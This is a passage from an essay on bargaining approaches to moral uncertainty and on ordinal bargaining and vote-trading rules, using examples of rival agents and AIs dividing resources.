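In her slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves takes the no-deal outcome to be a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory. If someone has 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10 per cent that it is seriously wrong, then with no deal they eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent. Any change to that probability is worse by one theory's standard, so the bargaining solution is the 90/10 lottery itself. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably require them to refrain. When there are only two options, the seriousness of the wrong doesn't affect the model's solution, because taking it into account would require comparing stakes between theories.

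Adding options makes it possible to compare the stakes of different issues within the same theory. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1m to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell gives the value to utilitarianism first and to common-sense morality second.

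| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Donate to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The two theories disagree about both choices, and failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each. The Nash bargaining solution is for Jenny to let two people die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each theory. Utilitarianism loses 1 on the killing and gains 19 on the donation, while common-sense morality loses 1 on the donation and gains 19 on the killing.

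If Jenny instead treats the two choices as separate bargains, each has only two options, so she tosses a coin for each. The result is worth 0 on average under both theories. There is also a one in four chance that she kills somebody and gives the money to the homeless, which is almost the worst combination under both theories.

### One, Two and Three with utilities

To run the model on One, Two and Three, we have to give them utilities. The following ones fit their rankings.

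| Agent | P | M | Q | R | No deal | Gain from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Two | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Three | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.305 | 0.295 |

The solution is to choose M with certainty, which gives an *N* of about 0.20. Moving 10 per cent of the chance from M to P would raise One's gain to 0.21 but lower Two's to 0.13 and Three's to 0.235, so *N* would fall to about 0.18. Moving some of the chance to Q or R also lowers *N*.

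If One's utility for M falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, One prefers the fight to M for certain. The solution becomes a lottery with about an 18 per cent chance of P and an 82 per cent chance of M, which is worth 0.59 to One and 0.49 to each of the others. All three rankings are the same as before. The solution is M for certain only if One's utility for M is at least about 0.63, so the result depends on a number that an ordinal agent does not have.

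A cardinal agent has a utility for M but may misreport it. If One's real utility for M is 0.7 and it claims 0.5, it gets the lottery, which gives it 0.75 instead of 0.7. Two and Three each drop from 0.6 to 0.49. The lie is consistent with One's ranking, so the others could expose it only by observing One's choices between lotteries. For example, if One had once chosen M over a 60 per cent chance of P and a 40 per cent chance of R, its utility for M could not be 0.5.

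### Choosing the no-deal outcome

Rival agents face an actual no-deal outcome, though they may disagree about the odds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so nothing would actually happen if the theories failed to agree. One can therefore choose whichever no-deal outcome gives the most sensible results. Besides the lottery over favourites, they consider doing nothing, and a point at which each theory gets the worst result available by its own standard. The worst results may come from different options, so this point need not be a possible outcome.

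The choice of no-deal point affects how often compromises win. Suppose two theories each assign 1 to their own favourite option, 0 to the other's favourite and 0.7 to a third option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if the no-deal point is the worst result for each theory, the third option is the solution for any split of credence between 30/70 and 70/30. If the no-deal point is instead the lottery over favourites, the range shrinks to between about 44/56 and 56/44, because a theory with more credence then has a better no-deal outcome as well as a larger exponent.

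Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of Abdullah illustrates another weakness of the worst-result point. Abdullah is considering four grant applications and divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism.

| Application | Utilitarianism for all species | Utilitarianism for humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
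| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and the worst-result point, Abdullah should fund the disease project if the migraine application never arrives and the cash transfers if it does, even though nobody would fund the migraine study. The application lowers the all-species theory's worst result from 10 to −50, which weakens that theory's bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative when setting the point. The lottery over favourites avoids the problem without that step, because the migraine study is no theory's favourite. Inferior copies of P are not favourites either, so One cannot get P by proposing them, as it could under the Borda rule.

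A party with a very bad no-deal outcome can end up conceding almost everything. Suppose someone has 99 per cent credence in a theory that prefers A to B by one unit, and 1 per cent in a theory that prefers B to A by one unit. If the no-deal outcome is 200 units worse than B for the first theory and exactly as good as A for the second, the Nash solution is to choose B for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe the model as more resistant to fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence dictates one's decisions, but not immune to it. Among rival agents, anyone who can make the no-deal outcome worse for the others can get a better deal, which gives them a reason to make threats.

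### Theories that the model cannot handle

The Nash formula needs a utility function, which theories with cyclic preferences lack, as do theories that judge a gamble by its worst possible result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they do not know how to adapt bargaining theory to include them. Expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation. Greaves considers purely ordinal theories less of a problem, presumably because a theory that also ranks lotteries consistently has von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. An agent that ranks only outcomes still has no such utilities.

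A theory on which all outcomes are equally good causes a different problem. Its gain is always zero, so *N* is zero for every option, and the model can only rule out options that are worse than no deal according to some theory. Greaves considers this near-silence bad, and thinks it points to a difference between bargaining and moral uncertainty. One could leave the indifferent theory out of the product, but a theory on which outcomes differ only minutely in value would still have as much influence as any other with the same credence, because the formula ignores scale. An indifferent theory also has no single best option to put into the no-deal lottery.

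Real negotiators could simply ignore an indifferent party. A nearly indifferent party is harder to deal with, because if it has the power to fight for its tiny preferences, the others have a reason to make concessions to it. It will probably accept a small concession if they can offer it something it cares about more.

### Lotteries and the independence axiom

The Nash bargaining solution can be a lottery that ranks above each of its possible outcomes. If someone has equal credence in two theories that disagree about A and B, the solution is to toss a coin, which ranks above both A and B. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that if A and B are equally good, a mixture of them is no better than either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not think this is an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from expected choiceworthiness has to violate some axiom of expected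 utility theory.

However, if the coin selects A and the person applies the rule again, she should toss the coin again. A merged AI could avoid this problem by bargaining only once, to choose the weights for a sum of the members' utilities. Every Nash solution also maximises some weighted sum, in which each party's weight is its exponent divided by its gain. For One, Two and Three in the first version of the example, the weights are 49.8, 36.7 and 13.5 per cent, and M has the highest sum. Three's share is lower than its original 20 per cent because it gains the most from the deal. These weights give a precise meaning to the 60–40 mix of values in Alexander's story, though the percentages in the mix need not equal the odds of winning a war. In the second version, the sum ranks P and M equally, so the agents would have to choose between them by lot once and keep to the result.

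Maximising *N* is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm grows more slowly as the gain gets larger, maximising *N* favours mixing and is risk-averse about which theory is correct. Suppose two theories have equal credence and the no-deal outcome is worth 0 to both. One act has an expected utility of 1.5 on each theory, and another has 2 on one theory and 1 on the other. If the theories' units are comparable, the two acts have equal expected choiceworthiness, but the first has a higher *N*, at 1.5 against about 1.41.

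If value is proportional to money spent, the Nash bargaining model recommends that a donor torn between two causes split their money in proportion to their credences. But it ranks this split equally with a lottery that gives everything to one cause, with the same proportions as chances. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be equally happy with the lottery, so they conclude that the model gives the wrong explanation of why many donors want to split.

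### One decision or all of them

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection is that the model's verdict depends on how much one bargains over at once. Jenny tosses two coins if she treats her choices separately (small worlds) but makes a trade if she combines them (a grander world). The grandest world would include every choice in her life, which she could not work through, and anything smaller seems arbitrary. By contrast, expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way when theories agree that two issues are separable.

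Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they are able to decide on at the time. Nobody can now decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should make the trade. The reply leaves open what it takes to be able to decide on a plan. It also seems to make the right act depend on a person's capacity for planning, which is odd for moral theories but quite natural for agents. Rivals who merge completely settle all their future choices at once, so the grandest world is the relevant one for them, provided that they can evaluate entire policies.

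The 2019 paper tentatively concludes that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. In the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead find the bargaining approach neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Theories that own a share of the resources

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, is more enthusiastic about bargaining. He imagines that a person divides her money and time among sub-agents, each committed to one moral theory, in proportion to her credence in that theory. If the sub-agents' aims do not affect each other, each spends its own share. Someone with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours reducing existential risk and 40 per cent in one that favours helping poor people would then split her donations 60/40. If their aims conflict, the sub-agents may trade.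 One that wants a larger population and one that wants a smaller population would cancel each other out, so both may do better by giving to a third cause that each considers nearly as good as its first choice.

A single choice is harder to share. Plant's example is someone with 40 per cent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 per cent credence that it is permissible, who would prefer to eat it. Serving 40 per cent of a portion of meat and 60 per cent of a salad would be a poor compromise, because it is still seriously wrong on one theory and barely better than a salad on the other. A lottery also ignores the stakes. Plant prefers a bargain over time, in which the person eats the salad now and the other theory gets something later, such as more charity work. The stronger sub-agent could insist on the meat, but it would then lose the weaker one's cooperation when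 it needs it. Among rival agents, this restraint works only if they expect to deal with one another again and neither can eliminate the other first.

Kaczmarek and colleagues turn the idea into a more exact model, the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it. The no-deal outcome is what happens if each spends its share as it likes, and the Nash solution without exponents divides any gains from trade. In their main example, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people. If she gives fractions *f*, *c* and *m* of her savings to fertility, contraception and malaria charities, the values are:

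- total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, a split worth 0 to both theories. Giving everything to the malaria charity is worth 3 to each and has the largest product of gains. Neither theory would fund the malaria charity on its own, because each would rather offset the other's spending.

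When the options are indivisible, each theory instead holds a lottery ticket that gives it a chance of deciding, and the theories can make contracts before the draw. In one case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and the person can block only one shaft to keep out a flood. On Peter Singer's view, saving the giraffes is worth 10 and saving the canaries 20. On Shelly Kagan's view, which gives canaries a lower moral status, they are worth 10 and 5. If she blocks neither shaft, some animals of each kind survive, which Kaczmarek and colleagues value at 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's. With equal credences, the draw has an expected value of only 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's, so both theories accept a contract to block neither.

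Sometimes no contract is possible. If someone has 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent credence that they must not, the lottery tickets leave a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. They offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as if the draw were real, but the person then takes whichever option had the highest chance of winning. This resembles Bostrom's trick, and rival agents would see through it for the same reason.

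A theory can get a better deal if it starts out owning a share of the money than if it has the same percentage chance of getting all of it. Lloyd's example is a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. The health theory is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the fraction of the money that goes to health, and the other theory is risk-neutral. If the no-deal outcome is a draw for the whole sum, 36 per cent for certain is as good for the health theory as its 60 per cent chance of everything. It therefore accepts a worse deal, and the Nash solution with exponents gives it only about half the money. If it owns 60 per cent from the start, it has no reason to accept less.

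The same applies to the paperclip and thumbtack AIs. If they could divide the universe 60–40 and each defend its part, a risk-averse AI would have no reason to give up any of its share. But if the alternative to a deal is a war that one of them wins outright, a risk-averse AI will accept a smaller share to avoid the gamble, and a rival that knows this can demand more. A risk-averse AI therefore has reason to hide its risk aversion.

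Lloyd's own model, the Property Rights Theory, also lets the theories' delegates make contracts about future choices, so that each can trade influence over choices that matter little to its theory for influence over those that matter more. In one example, two theories have equal credence, and the person has 100 units of money now and a 20 per cent chance of receiving another 100 later. On the first theory, it would be very bad if the later money went to the second theory's preferred cause. As insurance, the first theory's delegate lets the second theory's delegate decide how to spend all of today's money, in return for a promise that about 75 of the later units, rather than 50, will go to the first theory's preferred cause.

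Lloyd argues that if the later money arrives, the person should not keep to the contract, because it rests on outdated evidence. She should instead do what the theories would have agreed to if they had known from the start that the money would come, which is to give the first theory's cause about 55 units. Likewise, if her credences change, she should work out what the theories would have agreed to with the new shares. This is sensible for a person, because abandoning the contract wrongs none of her theories. But a rival agent that had made concessions for 25 extra units and received 5 would say that the other side had broken the deal, and an agent that expected its contracts to lapse whenever it lost power would not make such concessions in the first place.

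Lloyd also drops the Nash solution, because it would make the model inapplicable to anyone with credence in even one theory that lacks von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. He instead divides the gains from trade by a rule that uses only each theory's ranking of the possible agreements.

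## Bargaining from rankings alone

Economists have looked for bargaining rules that use only rankings since the 1960s, partly because a ranking is easier to obtain than a utility function. The Nash solution is not such a rule, because it can change while every ranking stays the same, as it did when One's utility for M fell. Zhang and Zhang (2014), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, show this with two parties, A and B, who divide a cake and get nothing if they disagree. If A's utility is its share and B's is the square of its share, A gets a third of the cake. If B's utility is simply its share, they split the cake evenly.

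### Why two parties are the hard case

A bargaining rule is ordinal if relabelling a party's utilities, while keeping their order, never changes the agreement it selects. In 1969 Lloyd Shapley proved that no ordinal rule for two parties is both efficient and even-handed. *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (Safra and Samet, 2004) lists the only four ordinal rules for two parties. One leaves both parties with the no-deal outcome. Two give one party the whole gain and leave the other at its no-deal level. The last gives each party the most it could get, which is not feasible for both at once.

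The cake shows why. Each division can be labelled with A's share and B's share, as fractions, so that the two labels add up to one, and no deal can be labelled 0 and 0. Squaring A's label and replacing B's label *b* with 1 − (1 − *b*)² leaves both rankings unchanged. The new labels of every division still add up to one, and no deal is still 0 and 0, so the set of available pairs is the same as before. A rule that uses only the numbers must therefore select the same pair, say ½ and ½. But A's new label is ½ when its share is about 71 per cent, so the rule now gives A that share instead of half the cake, although neither party's ranking has changed. Only the two divisions in which one party gets everything keep their labels.

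A rule can avoid this result by using facts about the cake. "Cut it in half", for example, depends on the amount of cake and not on anybody's utility. The AI researchers Zhang and Zhang take this approach, writing each party's demands as logical statements ranked by how firmly the party defends them. In their example, a husband wants a new car and, less firmly, a domestic holiday. His wife wants an overseas holiday, then a new kitchen, then to avoid borrowing. They can't have two holidays, and the car and the overseas holiday together require a loan. Both can have their first demand if the wife gives up her last, to avoid borrowing.

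Rival agents would have to agree on which facts their compromise should depend on. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs could each take half the universe, but dividing it equally by mass may not divide it equally by energy, and each AI will favour the measure that suits its product.

### A construction for three

With three parties the relabelling trick fails, because if three shares add up to one, the only relabelling that keeps the sum at one for every division leaves every label unchanged. Shapley found an ordinal rule for this case that is efficient and treats the parties alike. It is usually called the Shapley–Shubik rule because the economist Martin Shubik published it.

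Suppose three parties divide 100 units, each wants as much as possible, and no deal leaves them with nothing.

1. Find a claim for each party such that any two of them could have their claims in full if the third got only its no-deal amount. Any two claims must then add up to 100, so each is 50. Together they come to 150, which is too much.
2. Repeat the step with these claims in place of the no-deal amounts. Any two new claims must fit beside the third party's 50, so each is 25. Together they come to 75, which leaves something over.
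3. Keep going. The claims run 37.5, 31.25 and so on, and close in on 33⅓.

Each step depends only on whether a party is exactly as well off under one agreement as under another, so relabelling has no effect. With two parties, the procedure never settles. Each party first claims all 100 units, then nothing, because nothing remains if the other gets all 100, and then all 100 again.

A stronger agent gets more under this rule because its no-deal outcome is better. Suppose One, Two and Three can divide 100 units of resources between P, Q and R, and a fight is exactly as good for One as 40 units for certain, for Two as 30 and for Three as 15. Fighting would then waste 15 units. The rule gives each agent 5 of these, so they end up with 45, 35 and 20. An agent's attitude to risk matters only when it compares the fight with a sure amount. After that, it cannot gain by overstating how badly it needs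 more, and *Ordinal invariance in multicoalitional bargaining* makes the same point about a closely related rule. It can still exaggerate how well it would do in the fight.

*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs 2004) shows that no ordinal rule satisfies all of Nash's other axioms. If the independence axiom is weakened to apply only when certain reference agreements remain available, the Shapley–Shubik rule is the only ordinal rule for three parties that satisfies the axioms. For agents who want unequal treatment beyond what the no-deal outcome gives them, *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining* constructs infinitely many other ordinal rules for three parties. But the rankings don't determine which of these rules corresponds to weights of 45, 35 and 20.

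With four or more parties, several sets of claims can satisfy the first step. Safra and Samet solve this by taking each party's smallest possible claim when the starting point is feasible and its largest otherwise, and prove that the sequence still converges to an efficient agreement. The three-party rule also works without a referee. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a game of offers between pairs in which the equilibrium approaches the rule as the agents get more time to agree.

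The construction needs outcomes that vary smoothly, because it relies on agreements that leave a party exactly as well off as before. The four outcomes P, M, Q and R are too few for that.

### Going down the rankings together

*Fallback Bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) proposes a method for choosing from a finite set of options. Each party starts with a list containing only its first choice, then all add their second choices, then their third, and so on until some option is on everyone's list. *Reason-Based Choice* (De Clippel and Eliaz, 2009) gives an equivalent definition for two parties. Each party scores an option by how many others it ranks lower, and the option with the highest minimum score wins.

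One, Two and Three have no option in common at the first step. At the second step, all three have M, so M wins. The result is always efficient, but it need not be unique. For example, Jason's three views about whom to hire have no applicant in common until the third step, when all three applicants tie.

Inferior copies cause problems here, as they did under the Borda rule. The table shows what happens if One proposes two copies of P that everybody ranks directly below the original.

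| Step | One's list | Two's list | Three's list | On every list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R | None |
| 2 | P, copy 1 | Q, M | R, M | None |
| 3 | P, copy 1, copy 2 | Q, M, R | R, M, Q | None |
| 4 | P, copy 1, copy 2, M | Q, M, R, P | R, M, Q, P | M and P |

With a third copy, P wins outright. The agents could first delete every option that all of them rank below some other option, but One can get around this by offering three variants of P that each give Two and Three a little more than the last. One likes each variant slightly less than the last, while Two and Three like it slightly more, so none is deleted. The most generous variant is then the only option on every list at the fourth step.

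De Clippel and Eliaz count this sensitivity in the method's favour because they want to explain how people choose. Experimenters have found that people torn between two flats, one closer to work and the other near better schools, tend to pick the first when offered a third that is inferior to the first but not to the second. De Clippel and Eliaz model such a person as two inner selves who bargain. This supports using the method to describe people, but it gives rivals no reason to accept it. Brams and Kilgour recommend it when the parties can draw up a set of "reasonable" alternatives, but One has no incentive to help with that.

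The no-deal outcome gives some protection. Brams and Kilgour let a party mark an impasse in its ranking and refuse anything below it. Two and Three would rather fight than accept P, so they stop before reaching it, and P cannot win however many copies One invents. If all three prefer M to the fight, they still agree on M, but later. To mark the impasse, each agent must compare the options with the fight, and a ranking of the four outcomes doesn't include that comparison.

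Letting the parties rank an impasse also changes what a lie can achieve. Without an impasse, Two can get Q by falsely ranking M last, because Q then becomes the first option to appear in all three parties' top three. If One prefers war to Q and ranks impasse above Q, the same lie leads to war, which Two likes less than M. But if One and Three would both accept Q, Two can get it by claiming that it would accept nothing else. Brams and Kilgour think the risk of a result that is worst for everyone may deter such lies, especially when the parties know little about one another's rankings. That risk would be smaller for an agent that could study its rivals' code or past choices.

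### What a stronger agent would demand

Fallback bargaining ignores weights. If One had 98 per cent of the power and Two and Three had 1 per cent each, the method would still select M. With 51 per cent, One would get P from any majority rule, so it has a reason to refuse fallback bargaining.

Agent One could ask the agents to stop as soon as the same option is on the lists of agents who together hold a majority of the votes. With 45 per cent of the votes it would still get M, and with 51 per cent it would get P immediately. Or it could rely on its impasse, which it ranks higher the better its odds in a fight. That protects One but can prevent a deal. Suppose the two agents with opposite rankings of X, Y and Z both value Y at 0.6, and the stronger has a 70 per cent chance of victory. The stronger agent prefers the fight, worth 0.7, to Y, so no option is acceptable to both. Yet a lottery with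 a 30 per cent chance of X and a 70 per cent chance of Y would be better than the fight for both, worth 0.72 to the stronger agent and 0.42 rather than 0.3 to the weaker. They cannot find this deal by ranking X, Y and Z.

A third demand is to move down the ranking more slowly than the other agent. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs each rank every division of the universe in whole percentages. If they move down their rankings at the same pace, they meet at 50–50. If the paperclip AI takes two steps for every three the thumbtack AI takes, they meet at 60–40, the mix in Alexander's story.

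This works only because the list is evenly spaced. If someone adds options that give the paperclip AI 50.5, 51.5 and so on up to 99.5 per cent, the AIs meet where it gets 62.5 per cent, even though they still move down their rankings at the same pace. Fallback bargaining is efficient, even-handed and uses only rankings, but it isn't a counterexample to Shapley's theorem, because it counts places on a list and a continuous cake has no places to count. The spacing of the list serves as a substitute for a unit of utility, and whoever writes the list chooses that spacing.

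### Reaching the same result by making offers

Two agents can bargain without a third party to run the procedure. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) studies automated agents that take turns proposing an outcome. A rejected outcome cannot be proposed again, and the agents must accept the last one left. Suppose the agent that proposes first ranks six outcomes 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst, and the second agent ranks them 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The first agent can reject two offers and the second can reject three. The first can therefore avoid outcomes 1 and 2, and the second can avoid 6, 4 and 5, which leaves 3.

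Fallback bargaining selects both 3 and 6 here, at the fourth step. If the second agent went first, the result would be 6. Erlich and colleagues prove that when both agents know each other's rankings, the equilibrium is always one of the options fallback bargaining selects. An agent can avoid its worst outcomes in this way without knowing its rival's ranking, but if only one agent knows the other's ranking, that agent can do better. *Compromising on Compromise Rules* (2021) reaches the same set of options with shortlists, where one party names several candidates and the other picks one.

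Erlich and colleagues assume that both agents prefer any agreement to none and that a rejected offer is never made again. Rival agents could not rely on the second assumption unless something bound them to it.

### The Nash solution without utilities

In 1992 Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson restated the Nash solution for two parties in terms of the parties' preferences over lotteries that include the no-deal outcome, as Grant and Kajii explain in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*. An agreement is a solution if every objection to it fails. A party objects by insisting on a different agreement at some risk that the talks collapse. The objection fails if the other party would rather run the same risk by insisting on the original agreement than accept the new one.

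Kaczmarek and colleagues compared two agreements: G, which gives each party a gain of 4, and H, which gives the first party 2 and the second party 6. The Nash solution selects G. If G is proposed and the second party insists on H, it prefers this gamble to G only if the risk of collapse is below one third. The first party would rather gamble on G than accept H at any risk below one half, so it holds out whenever the second party is willing to object, and G survives. If H is proposed and the first party insists on G at a 40 per cent risk of collapse, the second party would rather accept G than run that risk, so H fails.

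The argument uses only two thresholds, one third and one half, and offering each party choices between a gamble and a sure agreement reveals both. The result doesn't conflict with Shapley's because the argument still relies on preferences over lotteries, even though it no longer uses utility numbers. An agent that ranks only G, H and no deal has no such thresholds.

The restatement extends the Nash solution to agents that violate the independence axiom, since they can still compare a gamble with a sure agreement. *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes* (Hanany and Safra, 2000) gives the conditions under which such agents have exactly one solution.

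### Rankings of outcomes, packages and lotteries

These results separate three kinds of agent by what they can rank.

| What the agent can rank | Methods open to it | What the result also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The listed outcomes | Borda rule, pairwise majority, fallback bargaining | Which options are on the list |
| Packages that vary smoothly, such as divisions of resources | Shapley–Shubik rule | At least three parties and a no-deal outcome |
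| Lotteries | Nash bargaining, in either form | The no-deal outcome |

An agent that ranks only outcomes can also use an impasse if it can compare those outcomes with the fight. Heitzig and Simmons's consensus rule needs the same single extra comparison.

A ranking of outcomes does not determine a ranking of packages. Suppose One prefers P to M and also prefers to control a particular factory. We cannot infer from these two preferences whether One would accept M in return for the factory. An agent that can rank packages can give up what matters less to it for what matters more, even if it cannot compare any lotteries.

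## Vote trading

Vote trading is one way to use a ranking of packages. Each of two parties votes against its preference on one motion in return for the other's vote on another motion. Bostrom's ten utilitarian delegates trade votes with the ninety egoists, giving way on most issues to win the one they care about most.

Suppose the two parties disagree about all of ten motions, and the delegates believe that a lottery will decide each one. Without a deal, the utilitarians have a 10 per cent chance of winning each motion. They could offer to vote with the egoists on nine motions in return for the egoists' votes on the tenth. The egoists' chances would then rise from 90 to 100 per cent on the nine and fall from 90 per cent to zero on the tenth. Both parties gain if the tenth motion matters less to the egoists, and more to the utilitarians, than the other nine do on average. Utilitarianism, with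 a tenth of the credence, would then get its way on one motion in ten. In Bostrom's parliament the motions are secretly decided by counting votes instead of drawing lots, but this does no harm here because the deal makes every vote unanimous.

Newberry and Ord argue that vote trading lets a parliament take account of stakes without comparing them between theories, since each party decides how much of its bargaining power to use on a motion. But a trade needs at least two motions. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread imagined a single decision between A and B, where A is vastly worse according to one theory and a tiny bit better according to a slightly more probable one. The first theory's delegates have nothing to offer in exchange for votes, so A wins. Another participant suggested adding dummy motions that never take effect, so that these delegates have something to concede.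 That works only if the delegates cannot tell which motions are dummies.

### Trades that need only a ranking

The egoists had to judge how much the tenth motion mattered compared with the average of the others, which an ordinal agent cannot do. If the agents know that a majority decides, a ranking of packages is enough. Suppose One, Two and Three are voting on two motions. One opposes the first, Two opposes the second, and the other two agents support each. Any two agents have a majority, so both motions pass. One ranks the four possible packages as follows:

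1. The first motion fails and the second passes.
2. Both fail.
3. Both pass.
4. The first passes and the second fails.

Two ranks the packages the same way, but with the motions swapped. If One and Two agree to vote against both motions, both fail, and each agent gets its second-ranked package instead of its third, without either having to say how much better it is.

If separate lotteries decide the two motions, the same trade raises the first motion's chance of failing from 45 to 80 per cent and the second's from 35 to 80 per cent. The table shows One's chances, in per cent.

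| | Best package | Second-best or better | Third-best or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 29 | 45 | 81 |
| Trade | 16 | 80 | 84 |

Neither row stochastically dominates the other, so One cannot decide whether to trade from its ranking alone. If One values the failure of the first motion at 3 and the passage of the second at 2, the trade raises its expected value from 2.65 to 2.80. If One instead values the failure of the first motion at 2.4, the trade lowers its expected value from 2.38 to 2.32, although its ranking is the same. The lottery gives other parties a reason to trade for small parties' votes, but agents with only ordinal preferences cannot tell how much those votes are worth to them.

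Even under majority rule, an agent has to rank many packages (64 for six motions), and it cannot always do this by looking at each motion separately. A participant in the *Polymath* thread gave the example of a delegate who opposes eating people but not cows, and whose vote on "we shouldn't eat people" would change if the parliament had just decided that cows are people. Most theory of vote trading assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that an agent's view of one motion doesn't depend on whether the others pass.

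### Three trades that harm everyone

Now suppose there are six motions, two for each pair of agents.

| Pair | First motion | Second motion |
|---|---|---|
| One and Two | One opposes | Two opposes |
| One and Three | One opposes | Three opposes |
| Two and Three | Two opposes | Three opposes |

The agent that opposes a motion values its failure at 3, and the other two each value its passage at 2. The results are the same whether each agent has one vote or they have the usual 45, 35 and 20, since any two have a majority. Without trades, all six motions pass, and each agent gets 8 from the four it supports.

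Each pair can gain by voting down both of its motions. Each of the two traders loses 2 on one motion and gains 3 on the other, while the third agent loses 4.

| Trades so far | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One with Two | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| One with Three as well | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Two with Three as well | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Every trade benefits both traders, but after three trades everyone is worse off than at the start. A voter does not gain by refusing to trade. If One and Two have traded, for example, Three gets 4 by staying out and 5 by trading with One.

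Riker and Brams (1973) named this problem in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. Most people had condemned vote trading in legislatures, while some economists had begun to argue that it makes the traders better off. Riker and Brams accept that it does, but point out that trades can harm everyone else. They conclude that occasional trading probably benefits society and that systematic trading may harm everybody. They also wanted to explain why, as E. E. Schattschneider described in a 1935 book on tariffs, legislators who meant to protect a few deserving industries ended up protecting industries so indiscriminately that the policy lost its point.

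The optimists argue that trading lets voters express how strongly they feel. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, trace this argument to a 1962 book by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In the example, the argument holds if the opponents feel strongly enough. If a motion's failure is worth 5 to its opponent instead of 3, the three trades raise each agent's total from 8 to 10. Trading benefits everyone if the failure is worth more than 4, the other two agents' combined loss, and harms everyone if it is worth between 2 and 4. Each pair trades in both cases, because the traders count only their own losses.

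The agents can tell which case they are in from their rankings alone, since each only has to compare the package in which everything passes with the one in which everything fails. But two of them may still trade even if they know they are in the bad case.

### Where trading stops

Riker and Brams suspected that trading might go on forever, because every trade changes the results that the other voters expect, giving them reasons to trade. In Casella and Palfrey's model, votes are paper ballots, each marked with a motion, and voters can exchange them before the count. A set of voters trades whenever every member prefers the package of results that an immediate vote would produce after the trade to the one it would produce without it. An allocation of ballots is stable if no set of voters can gain by another trade.

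Casella and Palfrey prove that from any starting point there is a finite sequence of trades that ends in a stable allocation. If every profitable trade has some chance of happening next, trading ends with probability one. The argument gives each voter a score, which is the number of votes they hold on each motion times how much that motion matters to them, added up over all motions. In the simplest trades, where two voters exchange one decisive vote on each motion, both give up votes on what matters less to them and gain votes on what matters more, so both scores rise. Since the number of ballots is limited, the scores cannot rise forever. Any numbers that preserve the voters' rankings of packages lead to the same conclusion.

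Some sequences of larger trades never end. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, seven voters consider four motions. Each of the first four voters values a different motion at 2 and the other three at −1, and the remaining three voters like all four motions. Without trading, every motion passes four votes to three, which gives each of the first four voters −1. These four can swap votes to defeat all the motions and get 0. Then the first two can swap back, which revives their two motions and gives them 1 each, while the other two drop to −2. When the other two also swap back, everyone returns to the starting point.

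When trading does stop, whether the result is efficient can depend on which groups of voters can trade. If any set of voters can trade, including all of them at once, a stable allocation always leads to an efficient package, because otherwise everyone would agree to another trade. If only pairs can trade, trading stops at 6 each in the six-motion example because no pair can improve on that, although all three agents would rather have 8.

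An efficient trade can also leave an outsider with nothing. If One and Two trade votes on all four motions that either of them opposes, they get 10 each and Three gets nothing. This outcome is efficient and stable. Three would like to offer One a deal in which both motions that Two opposes pass, while both that One opposes and one that Three opposes fail. One would get 12 and Three 7. But One has already given Two its ballots on the motions that Two opposes, and One and Three cannot pass those motions without them.

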